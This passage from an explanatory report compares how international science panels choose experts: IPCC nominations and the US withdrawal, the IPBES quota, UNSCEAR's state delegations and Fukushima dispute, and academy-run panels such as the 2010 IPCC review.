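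Governments also have influence through travel funding, because a ministry that cannot remove an author can still decline to pay for the author's travel. IPCC authors are unpaid, and their work takes several months on top of four meetings of lead authors. The IPCC expects governments and observer organisations to cover their nominees' travel, and keeps a trust fund for authors from developing countries and transition economies. In August 2025 the IPCC (2025) warned focal points that it could not guarantee this support.

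Governments therefore have little power over which of their nominees are selected, but considerable power over who is in the pool and who selects from it. The IPCC's process does better on the independence test than a system in which each state fills its own seat. It protects an author from pressure by one hostile ministry more reliably than it protects the whole panel from preferences that most ministries share.

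### The biodiversity panel's quota

IPBES, the biodiversity panel, took the IPCC as its model but gives government nominees a larger formal share of author places. Its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel selects the authors, and its rules say that no more than 20% should be nominated by "relevant stakeholders", meaning scientific organisations, centres of excellence and similar institutions. The IPCC's procedures contain no such limit. A later IPBES guide instead sets a target of 80% of experts nominated by governments and 20% by organisations.

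A strictly applied 20% quota would put the organisations' candidates at a serious disadvantage. In the first call for experts, in 2014, governments made 690 nominations and organisations 416, for 330 places. The quota would have given organisations' nominees at most 66 places, a success rate of 16%, and left at least 264 for government nominees, a success rate of 38%.

The expert panel did not keep strictly to the limit. Timpte, Montana and colleagues (2018), in *Engaging diverse experts in a global environmental assessment*, examined the published lists from the first three calls and found that organisations had nominated between 20% and 30% of the members of the expert groups. In total, governments had nominated 761 experts and organisations had nominated 260. The organisations' share was especially high in the task force on indigenous and local knowledge and in the regional assessments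 for Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. This suggests that the panel needed people whom governments had not nominated, although the lists do not record its reasons.

The quota also left influence unevenly spread among governments. Nominees came from 91 governments, but ten countries accounted for 42% of the government-nominated experts, led by France with 46 and Japan with 39. Twenty-two countries had one expert each.

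Governments also control entry to the IPBES Multidisciplinary Expert Panel. They nominate the candidates, then the regions consult and the plenary votes (IAP, *Scientific Excellence Sought in Nominations for IPBES Multidisciplinary Expert Panel*, 2025). The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) could only encourage its academies to publicize the call for nominations and advise interested scientists to contact their national focal points.

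Under the IPBES rules, the panel chooses authors from the lists of nominations, with no provision like the IPCC's for experts known through their publications. Gaps in the lists therefore tend to carry over to the teams. In the second call, natural scientists made up 84% of the nominees whose field Timpte and colleagues could identify and 80% of those chosen, while social scientists made up 4% of both. In 2016 IPBES adopted a formal procedure for filling such gaps, under which the panel tells governments and organisations what is missing and invites more nominations.

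The two kinds of nominee also overlap, since most government nominees belong to organisations too. Future Earth (2016) encouraged candidates for an IPBES assessment to seek nomination from both Future Earth and their own country, and to fill in the form twice. A scientist with both nominations could count towards either share, so a panel can meet its quota without changing who writes the report.

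## What happens when a government stops nominating its scientists?

In 2025 the US government stopped nominating scientists to the IPCC, and a group of American universities began nominating them instead. Observer organisations could already nominate scientists, but every earlier US administration had made its own nominations, so nobody knew how well the universities would manage without the government.

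### From a stop-work order to withdrawal

The change affected support staff first. In each IPCC working group, the co-chair from a developed country normally brings the funding for the technical support unit. In Working Group III, that co-chair was Kate Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist. Nine of the ten people in her unit were US personnel (Merner, 2025, *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*). From 14 February they could do no IPCC work, and NASA then ended the unit's contract (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025, *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*).

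About a week later, The Japan Times (2025) and other outlets reported a wider stop-work order for government scientists who took part in IPCC assessments. The administration also kept its delegation, including Calvin, away from the Hangzhou session, where governments agreed on the outlines of the Seventh Assessment. It was the first session the United States had missed. In March the administration dismissed Calvin as chief scientist. She remained co-chair, a post to which the IPCC's member governments had elected her. In August the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said he saw "no route to her leaving that role".

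In earlier cycles, a federal research programme advertised the IPCC's call for authors and the State Department nominated candidates. When the call opened in March 2025, the department nominated nobody and stopped paying for American authors to travel to meetings.

Ten universities and research institutes, all already IPCC observers, responded that month by founding the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a large scientific society, hosts the Alliance and opened an application portal on 20 March (AGU, *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access*, 2025). Scientists had until 4 April to apply. According to its webinar slides, *Nominations for Seventh Assessment Report of IPCC*, the Alliance would consider US citizens and anyone based at a US institution, and planned to forward every eligible person with appropriate experience.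 It also advised applicants to apply through the government if a federal process opened in time, but none did.

The Alliance made either 282 or 284 nominations, as the USAA-IPCC website gives both figures. For comparison, the US government had nominated 250 people for a single special report on cities. When the IPCC published its author list in August, 55 of the 664 people on it worked in the United States.

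On 7 January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC and 65 other international bodies and agreements. The IPCC replied the next day that participation was voluntary and open to all members of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, "with or without a formal announcement". The announcement changed little, since American officials had already missed both sessions in 2025, the American authors kept their places, and a future administration could apparently return just by sending a delegation. If states held the authors' seats, as they do on UNSCEAR, the government could have withdrawn its scientists too.

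### How many authors the United States lost

The previous assessment had 74 US-based authors, so the number fell by a quarter. But the IPCC chose fewer authors overall and gave more of the places to developing countries. Based on the IPCC's published percentages, the number of authors from other developed countries fell by about 18%. The same fall would have left the United States with about 60 authors, only a few more than it got. This estimate is rough because the IPCC seems to classify authors by citizenship, while Tandon counted US authors by workplace.

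Pamela McElwee, a Rutgers University professor who chairs the Alliance, also thinks the loss of federal support does not fully explain the decline. She said in Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* that she was not concerned about having fewer American authors, because "it's made space for other folks".

The mix of American authors changed more than the total. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency for weather, oceans and climate, had eight authors in the previous assessment. It has one in the new assessment, and according to the IPCC's list, that person retired on 30 April 2025, before the Bureau had finished choosing the teams. NOAA accounts for seven of the nineteen authors lost.

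Other published counts of American authors differ because they cover different people and roles. Inside Climate News counted 46, while Harvey and Schonhardt (2026), in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*, gave 63. The Alliance wrote in January 2026 that "more than 70" Americans and US-based experts were serving the IPCC.

| Source | Count | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tandon | 55 | Authors and review editors of the three main reports who work in the United States |
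| Inside Climate News | 46 | Authors of the same reports, probably those with US citizenship |
| Harvey and Schonhardt | 63 | Probably those who are US citizens or work in the United States |
| USAA-IPCC | More than 70 | US citizens and US-based experts in current IPCC roles, including committee members |

Inside Climate News does not explain how it arrived at 46, but it also reports that the United States has more authors than any other country. Britain has more by workplace, with 59, so the count is probably by citizenship. The figure of 63 would then fit the Alliance's eligibility rule, which covers both citizens and people based in the country. If so, the totals imply that 38 of the authors are US citizens working at home, 17 are foreign citizens working in the United States, and eight are Americans working abroad. The Alliance's larger figure adds committee members, and it may also include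 the five American authors of the cities report.

The best figure to compare with the earlier 74 is 55, because the two come from similar counts. Roston (2026), in *The IPCC's turbulent life after Trump*, put the 74 next to the Alliance's "more than 70", which makes it look as if the country had lost almost nobody. Inside Climate News compared its 46 with 210 Americans in the fifth assessment cycle, which could make the recent loss look too large. If there were 74 in the sixth cycle, most of that decline happened before 2025, and such a steep drop suggests that the 210 includes more roles or more reports.

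The Alliance's nominees seem to have done about as well as other candidates. If all 63 authors came from its list, 22% of its nominees were selected, compared with 18% of all nominations. The true rate could be lower, since other observers, Bureau members or foreign governments may have nominated some of the 63. In Working Group I, North and Central America and the Caribbean supplied 14% of the authors in both assessments, although the region's share of nominations fell from 15% to 12%. Those figures include Canada and Mexico, so they could hide a larger American loss.

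### What the universities could not replace

The Alliance could nominate federal scientists but could not protect their jobs. McElwee told Harvey and Schonhardt that the number of federal scientists who put their names forward "dropped precipitously", because they felt they could not take on the role. Yet Gavin Schmidt, who directs a NASA climate institute, had written in February that there was "no blanket prohibition" on US scientists serving with the IPCC. If he was right, many federal scientists may have stayed away without an explicit ban. Staying away would have been a reasonable precaution at agencies that were dismissing staff.

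Kevin Gurney, a university scientist working on the cities report, made the same distinction in Inside Climate News' *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC Despite the Administration Pulling Out* (2025), saying that as an academic he had freedoms that colleagues in federal agencies lacked. An observer organisation can therefore nominate scientists when a government refuses to, but this is much less help to scientists whom that government employs. This limit matters most in fields where the government employs many of the leading experts.

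The universities also could not take their country's place in the plenary, where member governments make the IPCC's decisions by consensus. The United States had no say at Hangzhou when governments argued over whether a chapter title should mention tipping points, or when India wanted to drop a chapter on climate information. Unless the government changes course, no American official will help approve the summaries line by line, although American scientists will help write the reports.

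How much this matters is debatable. Skea told Keating and colleagues that about 60 member countries miss every session and that nobody at Hangzhou mentioned the American absence. Attendance is often poor: 124 of the 195 members went to Hangzhou, and IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, recorded 89 at the Lima session in October 2025. Robert Kopp, a climate scientist on the Alliance's steering committee, thought the missing signature might not matter much while the government had no intention of negotiating on climate. Some campaigners saw a benefit in the absence, according to Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting*, because a US delegation might have opposed finishing the reports in time for the UN's 2028 review of climate action.

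These points are persuasive for the short term, since a hostile delegation can do more damage than an absent one in a body that works by consensus. But absence may cause problems later if a future administration wants to use the Seventh Assessment, because opponents at home can object that their country did not help approve the summary.

The IPCC coped better with the loss of Calvin's support unit. One US official had told Scientific American that losing it would ensure delays in the working group. The IPCC has since rebuilt part of the unit elsewhere, with a head of science in Germany, two posts in Luxembourg and a senior science officer in Malaysia. Before most of these staff had started, Working Group III compiled its 1,211 nominations within four days of the deadline and chose its authors on the same timetable as the other groups. However, it already had an office in Malaysia to build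 on, which American money had helped set up.

### Resilient rules or rich universities?

Gurney called the IPCC resilient, and the 2025 author selection supports this. The rules already let observers nominate authors without a government's permission, and the scientists on the Bureau, rather than officials in Washington, chose among the nominees. Designers of another panel could copy those rules.

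But the rules worked as well as they did because the United States had institutions ready to use them. Ten American institutions already held observer status, and a large scientific society could put a nomination portal online within weeks. The Alliance promised no travel money at first, but it and the American Geophysical Union later raised some. Skea told Inside Climate News that the Americans writing the cities report also attended meetings in person with philanthropic support.

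Institutions elsewhere could not have set all this up after the call for authors opened, because the call lasted less than six weeks and the IPCC plenary, which considers applications for observer status, meets only once or twice a year. The IPCC had 263 observer organisations by March 2026, with 20 more applying, but an observer in another country may have no reason to look for candidates in Chad or Laos. The US Alliance told foreign scientists based outside the United States to apply through their own governments.

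There seems to be no documented case of a poorer country announcing a similar withdrawal, so we cannot count how many scientists lose their places when one does. The closest parallel is a focal point that nominates nobody, which is less visible and leaves scientists to find an observer organisation willing to nominate them. In its guidance for the 2025 call, the InterAcademy Partnership (2025) told scientists with no focal point that it "may be able to assist" if they could find no other suitable organisation. It advised those whose focal point did not reply to send a reminder and consider approaching an observer organisation too.

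That advice is useful, but it is much less than the Americans had. Future Earth works across many countries, but its few successful nominees could not make up for every inactive focal point. Tandon notes that some IPCC scientists have found it is often easier for southern researchers to apply through a northern institution. This helps those who have already moved or have close colleagues abroad. The others may never appear on a list of nominees, so their number is unknown.

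The American withdrawal could also make it harder for scientists from poorer countries to take part after the IPCC has chosen them. Voluntary contributions go into a trust fund that, among other things, helps authors from developing countries attend meetings. Keating and colleagues estimate that the United States has provided about 30% of these contributions since 1988. In 2024 it gave around $1.8 million, almost five times as much as Germany, the next-largest donor. The IPCC (2025) was already warning of limits on help for these authors in August 2025.

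The fund's prospects have since worsened. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026) reports that the head of the UN Environment Programme warned at the March session in Bangkok that the fund could run out before the assessment cycle ends. The secretariat's options included severe cuts and a move to fully virtual work. Skea was more confident because other countries had filled the gap when the first Trump administration cut its contributions in 2017, and Sweden had now promised to increase its contribution by 150%. But the October session in Addis Ababa ended without agreement on a budget, leaving what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) calls a "serious funding crisis".

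The United States is partly responsible for that crisis. Spending had exceeded contributions for several years, and governments meeting in Addis Ababa were also deadlocked over when to publish the reports. The shortage of money will affect authors unequally. An American author can ask the Alliance or a foundation for a plane ticket, but an author from a country without such donors may depend on the trust fund that the US government used to support.

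## How do state delegations work in the UN radiation committee?

Each of UNSCEAR's 31 member states fills its own seat. Nobody could get round their government there as American universities could at the IPCC, where authors hold their places as individuals. The committee leaves safety standards to other bodies and has no power to make recommendations about nuclear tests.

### Inside a delegation

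Each state designates a representative, who may come from a national institute with its own interest in radiation. Hans Vanmarcke, a physicist who led research groups at Belgium's nuclear research centre, had headed the Belgian delegation since 2008 by the time he became the committee's chair, according to Focus on Belgium. His successor as chair, Gillian Hirth, was deputy chief executive of ARPANSA, Australia's radiation protection agency.

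The delegations meet once a year in Vienna. Wolfgang Weiss of Germany, who chaired the committee in 2012, expected more than 140 scientists at future sessions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 22nd meeting* (2013). The committee had 27 member states at the time, so that would be about five people per state. The delegates elect a chair, three vice-chairs and a rapporteur for two sessions at a time. They reach most decisions by consensus, which gives even a small delegation some power to delay a text.

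Governments also influence what the committee studies. Argentina's delegate told the same 2012 meeting that his government had formally requested the committee's report on when an illness can be attributed to radiation. When a Chinese delegate asked about risks to women, Weiss invited interested countries to request such a study when they discussed the future programme of work.

The UN Environment Programme runs the small secretariat that manages the drafts between sessions, and the states do not choose its staff. The programme's delay in appointing a new secretary was one reason the committee had to postpone its 2018 session. The committee asked the UN's internal oversight office to make sure that the recruitment was based on scientific qualifications. Staffing was still a problem in October 2025, when the *EU Statement* (2025) stressed the need to finish filling the secretariat's posts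 and welcomed a review of who should run it.

### Bargaining over the first seats

The General Assembly founded the committee on 3 December 1955 with resolution 913 (X). The draft resolution had named eleven states: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Japan, Sweden, the Soviet Union and the United States. Three of them had already tested nuclear weapons, whose fallout the committee was to study. India and the Soviet Union wanted to add several neutral and communist states, including mainland China. A compromise with the United States added Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico instead, and China did not join until 1986.

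Some historians of science argue that governments designed the committee partly for non-scientific purposes. Radioactive dust can reveal a good deal about a distant bomb test, so a worldwide network for measuring fallout was also useful for spying on rivals. On this account, some of the same governments wanted to play down a joint project from which the public might learn more about fallout, and a long study gave them a reason to delay a test ban. State delegations would have suited both purposes, because a government that picks its own scientists keeps some control over what they share.

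The committee's later influence fits this account less well. In 2010 Australia's representative said that the committee's early work had laid the scientific ground for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended most testing above ground. Australia, as a member of the committee, had an interest in praising it, and the treaty had other causes, including public protest. But if Australia was even partly right, the committee was not as harmless as some governments had hoped. Their motives in 1955 are therefore a poor guide to the committee's later work, though they help to explain why states hold the seats.

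### From fifteen states to thirty-one

The committee has grown in four steps. The Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation* lists the first three.

| Year | States added | Total | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Founding members | 15 | 20% |
| 1973 | Germany, Indonesia, Peru, Poland, Sudan | 20 | 15% |
| 1986 | China | 21 | 13% |
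| 2011 | Belarus, Finland, Pakistan, Republic of Korea, Spain, Ukraine | 27 | 14% |
| 2021 | Algeria, Iran, Norway, United Arab Emirates | 31 | 16% |

A state with relevant expertise can wait a long time for a seat on the committee. Ukraine, where the Chernobyl accident happened in 1986, got its own seat only twenty years after it became independent in 1991. As an observer in 2010, it complained that this status limited its part in discussions and gave it no say in decisions.

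The United Nations' *Amid 'Renaissance of Nuclear Energy', Users Eager to Evaluate Risk, Establish Safety* (2010) summarises that year's debate over the six candidates, which was about both science and status. The committee thought scientists from some of the six would be useful but worried that a large increase in membership would make it less efficient. It suggested inviting outside experts for particular topics instead. Pakistan argued that the committee had not kept pace with the UN's growth. One idea was for neighbouring countries to form mixed delegations, but India said it would not share its seat. Belarus complained that one existing member had contributed nothing.

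A selection committee could have chosen the best two or three Ukrainian scientists without deciding anything about Ukraine's standing. The General Assembly had to either admit Ukraine as a state or leave it out, and it eventually admitted all six states. Weiss later said that the larger membership would lengthen discussions but add considerable value.

### The entry rules and the 2027 list

The UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (2019), resolution 73/261, sets out the current procedure for joining the committee. A state can express interest at any time by sending a diplomatic note to the UN Secretary-General, who gives the Assembly a list of interested states every ten years. The first list came in 2017 and the next is due in 2027. In the year after the list, each state on it may send one scientist to the committee's annual session as an observer. During that first year,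 the observer outlines what the state could contribute. The Assembly decides on membership in the fourth year, after considering the committee's advice.

The 2017 candidates show how to count the four years. Algeria, Iran, Norway and the United Arab Emirates attended as observers from the 2018 session onwards, as the UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (2020) confirms, and the Assembly took its decision in December 2021. Suppose Chile, which is not a member, sends its note in early 2027:

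| Step | 2017 candidates | A state on the 2027 list |
|---|---|---|
| The Secretary-General passes on the list | 2017 | 2027 |
| The state sends its first observer and outlines its expertise | 2018 | 2028 |
| The Assembly decides | December 2021 | 2031 |
| First session as a full member | 2022 | 2032 |
| The Secretary-General's review of the enlargement falls due | 2025 | 2035 |

If Chile became interested in 2028 instead, it would have to wait for the 2037 list and could not expect a decision before 2041. Even the 2031 date is uncertain, because the Assembly can add members only after a full review of the costs and "if the secretariat of the Scientific Committee is appropriately strengthened". Posts were still vacant in late 2025, so that condition could be hard to meet.

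In 2010, Canada asked for criteria to measure a state's ability to contribute. The Secretary-General suggested a framework of criteria and indicators in a report on membership and its costs (United Nations, 2011). Under the 2018 procedure, candidates may use this framework to make their case, and the committee must use it when advising on whether a candidate has shown "a fair degree of participation". The framework is a guide and sets no minimum score. The Assembly must consider the committee's advice but need not follow it. The procedure covers only the addition of members, so it can't be used to remove a member that does nothing.

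In 2018 the United States tried to add a political test for observers. Its amendment, the UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (2018), would have made the Assembly consider the first two articles of the UN Charter, which cover matters such as the peaceful settlement of disputes, before admitting one. The amendment named no country, but Iran was one of the four candidates. The Assembly's Fourth Committee rejected it by 17 votes to 7, with 114 abstentions, according to the committee's report, also titled *Effects of atomic radiation* (2018). The original wording was then kept by 136 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against.

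The argument returned when the four states were about to join. In its *EoP on Draft Resolution on the UN Scientific Committee* (2021), Iran's delegation thanked other countries for supporting its membership and spent several paragraphs attacking Israel, which had just criticised it. The Assembly still adopted that year's resolution without a vote. Most governments evidently wanted to keep the wider quarrel out of the decision, but a body whose seats belong to states cannot stop those states from pursuing it.

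### The Fukushima assessment

After the meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, more than 80 experts worked on the committee's assessment of the accident at no cost to the UN. The national representatives proposed the experts, and the committee says it then chose people for scientific excellence and competence. The delegations therefore influenced who wrote the assessment as well as who approved it.

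The committee submitted its main findings to the General Assembly in 2013 and published the full report in April 2014. It expected no "discernible" rise in disease from radiation among the public or the plant's workers. It also ruled out a large increase in thyroid cancer like the one after Chernobyl, because doses had been much lower.

Some delegates were angry before the report was finished. *Shocked UNSCEAR members in Belgium protest*, Molitor's report for the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, describes a tense meeting in Vienna in 2013 at which the Belgian delegation threatened not to sign. Its members thought the draft minimised the accident. They objected that average doses concealed the higher ones, that the draft excluded risks to the fetus from the start, and that it took too little account of research on low doses. Some delegates wanted to convey that doses below 100 millisieverts have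 no health effects. (A typical person receives two or three millisieverts a year from natural sources.) The organisers offered to include the objections of the Belgians and others, mainly British experts, in a revised text.

The English version of Molitor's article should be read with some caution. Its translator, Alex Rosen, is a German doctor who later helped write a critique of the report, and Molitor's sympathies are clear. But Molitor gives specific details, including which countries' experts took which side, and Vanmarcke had presented his critical impressions to the Belgian radiation protection association.

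In June 2014, 19 national affiliates of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a federation of doctors' groups, published a joint critique of the committee's Fukushima report. *IPPNW affiliates criticize UNSCEAR report on Fukushima* (2014), a post on the federation's Peace and Health Blog, quotes Rosen describing the committee as made up of "delegates from nuclear states with vested interests". In a covering letter, Rosen wrote that the report drew mainly on the nuclear industry's publications rather than independent sources.

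Keith Baverstock, a former radiation adviser at WHO's European office, went further, telling The Asahi Shimbun that the report lacked transparency and independent verification and that the UN should disband the committee. The German newsletter Strahlentelex summarised his longer argument that if nuclear states supply most of the expertise, they are policing themselves. He wanted the UN to commission a new report from a wider group that included critics of nuclear power.

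UNSCEAR (2015) replied in an appendix to a review of new research.

| Criticism | The committee's reply |
|---|---|
| It chose a low estimate of the radioactive release, by scientists at a Japanese state agency | It based public doses mainly on measurements of soil and food; a larger release would have implied more fallout on land than people had measured |
| Averages hide the people who received more | The report gave the spread: local doses could be two to three times the district average |
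| Workers' doses came from TEPCO, the company that ran the plant | No independent data existed; the committee recalculated doses for some workers and mostly agreed, but had doubts about readings before April 2011 |
| It did not assess doses to the fetus | These were similar to the doses it had estimated for adults and children |
| "No discernible increase" sounds like no harm | The phrase means that disease statistics would probably not reveal extra cases, not that there would be none |

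The replies about data are fairly strong. The dispute over "discernible" is harder to settle because it concerns what a scientific committee ought to tell people. If 350,000 people in a population of a million would get cancer anyway, chance alone could move that total by several hundred, so nobody could detect 200 extra cases in the statistics, though 200 more people would be ill. The doctors wanted an estimate of these undetectable cases. The committee advised against calculating one from very low doses because the uncertainty is too great, but accepted that health authorities might do so to compare options.

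Scientists for Accurate Radiation Information, a group that rejects the assumption that every dose carries some risk, criticised the committee from the opposite side. The group wanted the committee to tell residents unconditionally that going home would not increase their risk of cancer, which the committee did not do. The published report therefore stopped short of what the delegates who favoured a 100-millisievert threshold seem to have wanted, although it is unclear how much the Belgian protest contributed to this.

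More than 30 experts from twelve member states and one observer country contributed to the committee's update on Fukushima, released in March 2021. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the new estimates of public doses were lower than or comparable to the old ones. The 2013 report had left open the possibility of a detectable rise in thyroid cancer among the most exposed children. The committee now considered this unlikely in every age group and attributed the many cancers that doctors had found in Fukushima's children to very sensitive screening. In *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, Kataoka Ryohei of the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese anti-nuclear group, called the update a "unilateral assessment".

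### Capture or working dissent?

If governments or the nuclear industry had captured the committee, its findings would serve their interests whatever the evidence showed. The critics had reason to suspect this. In 2013, 20 of the 27 member states had nuclear power plants, compared with about one in six UN members. Some governments also say openly that they value the committee for making nuclear power easier to accept. In *Effects of Atomic Radiation*, a statement to the General Assembly, India's delegation praised the committee's work for helping to "dispel the unfounded fears" behind public opposition.

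But nuclear power does not explain which side each country's experts took in Vienna. Molitor placed experts from Russia, Belarus, the United States, Poland and Argentina in the camp that played down the risks of low doses, though Belarus and Poland had no power reactors at the time. The objectors included experts from Belgium and Britain, which had reactors, and they had support from Australia, which had none. Molitor also noted that experts from the same country can disagree. Eight countries are too few to prove much, but they do not fit a simple theory of national interest well.

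The later treatment of the dissenters is stronger evidence that states were not enforcing a line. Three years after the protest, the delegations elected Vanmarcke as chair, according to the UN Information Service's *UN Scientific Committee concludes 63rd session* (2016). Hirth, from another of the objecting delegations, succeeded him in 2019 and was chair when the update came out. Belgium also kept Vanmarcke as its representative after the protest, although it could have replaced him.

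A sceptic could answer that high office makes people less outspoken. As chair, Vanmarcke (2018) listed "unhelpful controversy about low-dose risks" among his reflections in *Future of Radiation Protection*. He could have been criticising either side, and the same slide mentions the limited power of studies on low doses, which is a good scientific reason for caution.

Later evidence on the size of the release also supports the committee. Its 2013 calculations used 120 petabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine and 8.8 of radioactive caesium, near the bottom of the published ranges of 100 to 500 and 6 to 20. One Japanese group later raised its estimates to 151 and 14.5, but several other new estimates were also towards the low end. In its update, the committee settled on 120 and 10. That the original figures held up makes it less likely that the committee chose them to please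 Japan.

Baverstock's complaint about independent verification is harder to answer, because the committee largely checked its own work. Weiss, the committee's chair during the assessment, was a senior adviser on the 2015 review, which found nothing that threatened the assessment's conclusions. The reviewers did examine outside research, about 80 publications in that first round, and this limited how far they could stray from the evidence, but they still decided which studies mattered and which had flaws.

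Critics suspected that a Japanese donation had bought a reassuring report. The committee replied that the experts lent by states mattered more than the money, and it named other donors, including Germany and Sweden. This reply makes it less likely that one donor bought the result, but it also confirms how much the committee depends on national institutes for its authors. Argentina had warned in 2012 that voluntary funding could appear to compromise the committee's independence, which was partly why Argentina preferred to contribute in kind.

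The Fukushima dispute looks more like dissent that worked than capture. Delegates disagreed sharply, an objecting minority got a promise of changes, and its leader suffered no visible penalty. A milder bias is still possible. If most governments recruit from the same small profession of radiation specialists, their delegates may share assumptions without any ministry imposing them. Outsiders like Baverstock can get a seat only if a state sends them.

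The committee also made its internal disagreements hard for outsiders to see. Molitor reports that it refused to record in its minutes a Belgian expert's letter about another delegate's conflict of interest, and the public learned of the 2013 argument from a journalist. If the committee had been required to describe rival views, as the IPCC is, and to include a signed minority statement when delegations could not agree, readers in Fukushima could have seen what the Belgians objected to and how the others answered.

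## How do science academies and scientific unions choose experts?

Academies or scientific unions could choose a scientist for a panel even if no state would send that scientist to UNSCEAR, because no ministry has to approve their choice.

An academy of sciences is a society of distinguished researchers, usually national, that elects its own members. Scientific unions, the international associations for particular disciplines, mostly have organisations rather than individuals as members. The International Union of Crystallography, for example, admits one organisation per country except in extraordinary circumstances. A council of national delegates runs the International Union of Geodesy and Geophysics (IUGG), which covers the physics of the earth, under its *Statutes and By-Laws of the Union of Geodesy and Geophysics* (2024).

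### The two joint bodies

The InterAcademy Partnership has 153 member academies of science, medicine and engineering in more than 100 countries. They elect a board of six, with three members from high-income countries and three from other countries (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025). The *Statutes* of the InterAcademy Panel, one of the networks that later formed the Partnership, required new member academies to choose their own members "essentially on the basis of scientific merit" and not to exclude anyone for their ideology, ethnicity, religion or gender.

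A council for the natural sciences and one for the social sciences merged in 2018 to form the International Science Council. Its membership is more mixed. Its *Report of the Second ISC General Assembly (2021)* (2024) counts 40 unions and associations and over 140 national and regional organisations. These include research councils, which fund research and are often part of the state.

Under the International Science Council's *Statutes and Rules of Procedure* (2025), unions hold 40% of the vote on most matters, academies and research councils 40%, and other scientists' organisations 20%. There are far fewer unions than national bodies, so one union's vote counts for roughly as much as three or four national bodies' votes. Academies from the same country share a single vote. The members elect a governing board of up to 16 people, who serve in a personal capacity but may still have government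 jobs. For example, Kenya's state science commission, NACOSTI (2025), announced that its director general sits on the board.

### From a request to a published study

The academies created the InterAcademy Council, now part of the Partnership, to advise governments and international organisations. The UN's disaster-risk office, for example, might ask for a study of very large volcanic eruptions. The National Research Council's *Knowledge and Diplomacy* (2002) reprints the InterAcademy Council's rules for studies.

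The council's executive director first writes a prospectus with the office, covering the question, the expertise the panel needs, the budget and the arrangements for review. The office can name the countries it would like advice from. The council's board then votes on the prospectus, which needs a two-thirds majority. In 2010 the board had 18 members, mostly presidents of academies, so a prospectus needed 12 votes. If it passes, the office or another sponsor agrees to pay.

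Next, the council asks every academy in the network for names. The office may also suggest people, but it has no say in the final decision. Staff consult board members and draw up a slate, which again needs the approval of two-thirds of the full board. No academy president can veto a candidate alone, because blocking the slate takes seven of the 18 members. But the board may leave the approval to its two co-chairs, who also decide whether candidates with commercial or political ties can serve.

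Outside experts review the panel's draft. The co-chairs appoint two monitors, who decide which of the reviewers' points the panel must address. When the monitors are satisfied, the co-chairs clear the report for publication, with the panel's members as its authors. The report goes to the public as well as to the disaster-risk office, so the office cannot suppress a conclusion it dislikes. The office's influence comes earlier, when it helps to frame the question and decides whether to fund the study.

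The Partnership has since used a similar procedure. In 2018 it planned a study of how institutions evaluate research, and the Royal Irish Academy's *Call For Nominations Of Experts* (2018) gave Irish candidates 20 days to come forward. The Partnership had already picked the panel's two co-chairs, who would have the most influence over the report, so academies could nominate people only for the other 10 to 12 seats.

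### How the Science Council finds people

The Science Council asks its member organisations to suggest people for its own standing committees, and its board selects the committee members. According to the International Science Council's *ISC Standing Committees 2022-2025* (2022), each member organisation could propose one candidate for each of four committees. The call went out on 26 April 2022 and closed on 31 May, and the board planned to fill all four committees, each with up to 12 people, by 9 June. The board had also appointed four senior advisers, partly to make sure the committees included people from policy, business and civil society.

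The rules for temporary working groups are looser. The board "should take advice" on their composition from members and the Council's fellows, but it need not choose from a list of nominees, and it can appoint a chair from outside. A scientific panel with a limited task would probably be such a group. If so, academies and unions would have a weaker right to nominate people to the panel than to the Council's finance committee.

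The Council also nominates experts for UN bodies. As an observer organisation at the IPCC, it can nominate authors but has no part in selecting them. Candidates for the Seventh Assessment had to send their forms to one of the Council's science officers by 10 April 2025, a week before the IPCC's own deadline, according to PreventionWeb's *Call for nominations* (2025). The International Science Council's *Call for experts to participate in the scoping meeting* (2024) said that staff needed to review every nomination before passing it on. Neither call gave any grounds on which the Council might reject a candidate, so a rejected candidate would find it hard to know whether the Council or the IPCC was responsible.

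### The academies review the IPCC

The best-documented panel that academies have chosen is the one that reviewed the IPCC in 2010. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment had wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers were likely to vanish by 2035, and the release of climate scientists' emails had added to public suspicion. The IPCC's leaders decided to seek an outside review and agreed its terms with UN officials (IPCC, 2010). On 10 March, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, jointly asked the InterAcademy Council to carry it out. Roseanne Diab, a South African environmental scientist who became the review's vice-chair, wrote in *Climate Change Research* that the council got the job partly because it represented merit-based academies from around the world (Diab, 2011).

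The council asked science and engineering academies for nominations, and within about two months its board had appointed a committee of twelve. Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, chaired the committee. Four members worked wholly or partly in the United States, and the others came from Brazil, Britain, China, France, India, Malaysia, the Netherlands and South Africa. Selection through academies kept governments from filling the seats, but it still allowed government employees to serve, such as the Malaysian member, who worked for his country's science ministry.

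More than 400 people gave the committee their views, including critics of the IPCC. Twelve outside experts reviewed the draft in August, and the council delivered the report on 30 August, less than six months after the request. This was fast, but reviewing one organisation's procedures is a much smaller job than assessing a field of science.

The committee had awkward ties to the body it was reviewing. The UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent organisations, had signed a $950,000 contract for the work, and seven governments contributed money. The IPCC's chair, Pachauri, had signed the request for the review and helped set its terms, which covered the IPCC's procedures but not whether its science was right. Both review monitors also sat on the board that had appointed the committee. Despite these ties, the committee criticised much of the IPCC's management and recommended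 limiting the chair to a single term, when Pachauri was already serving his second.

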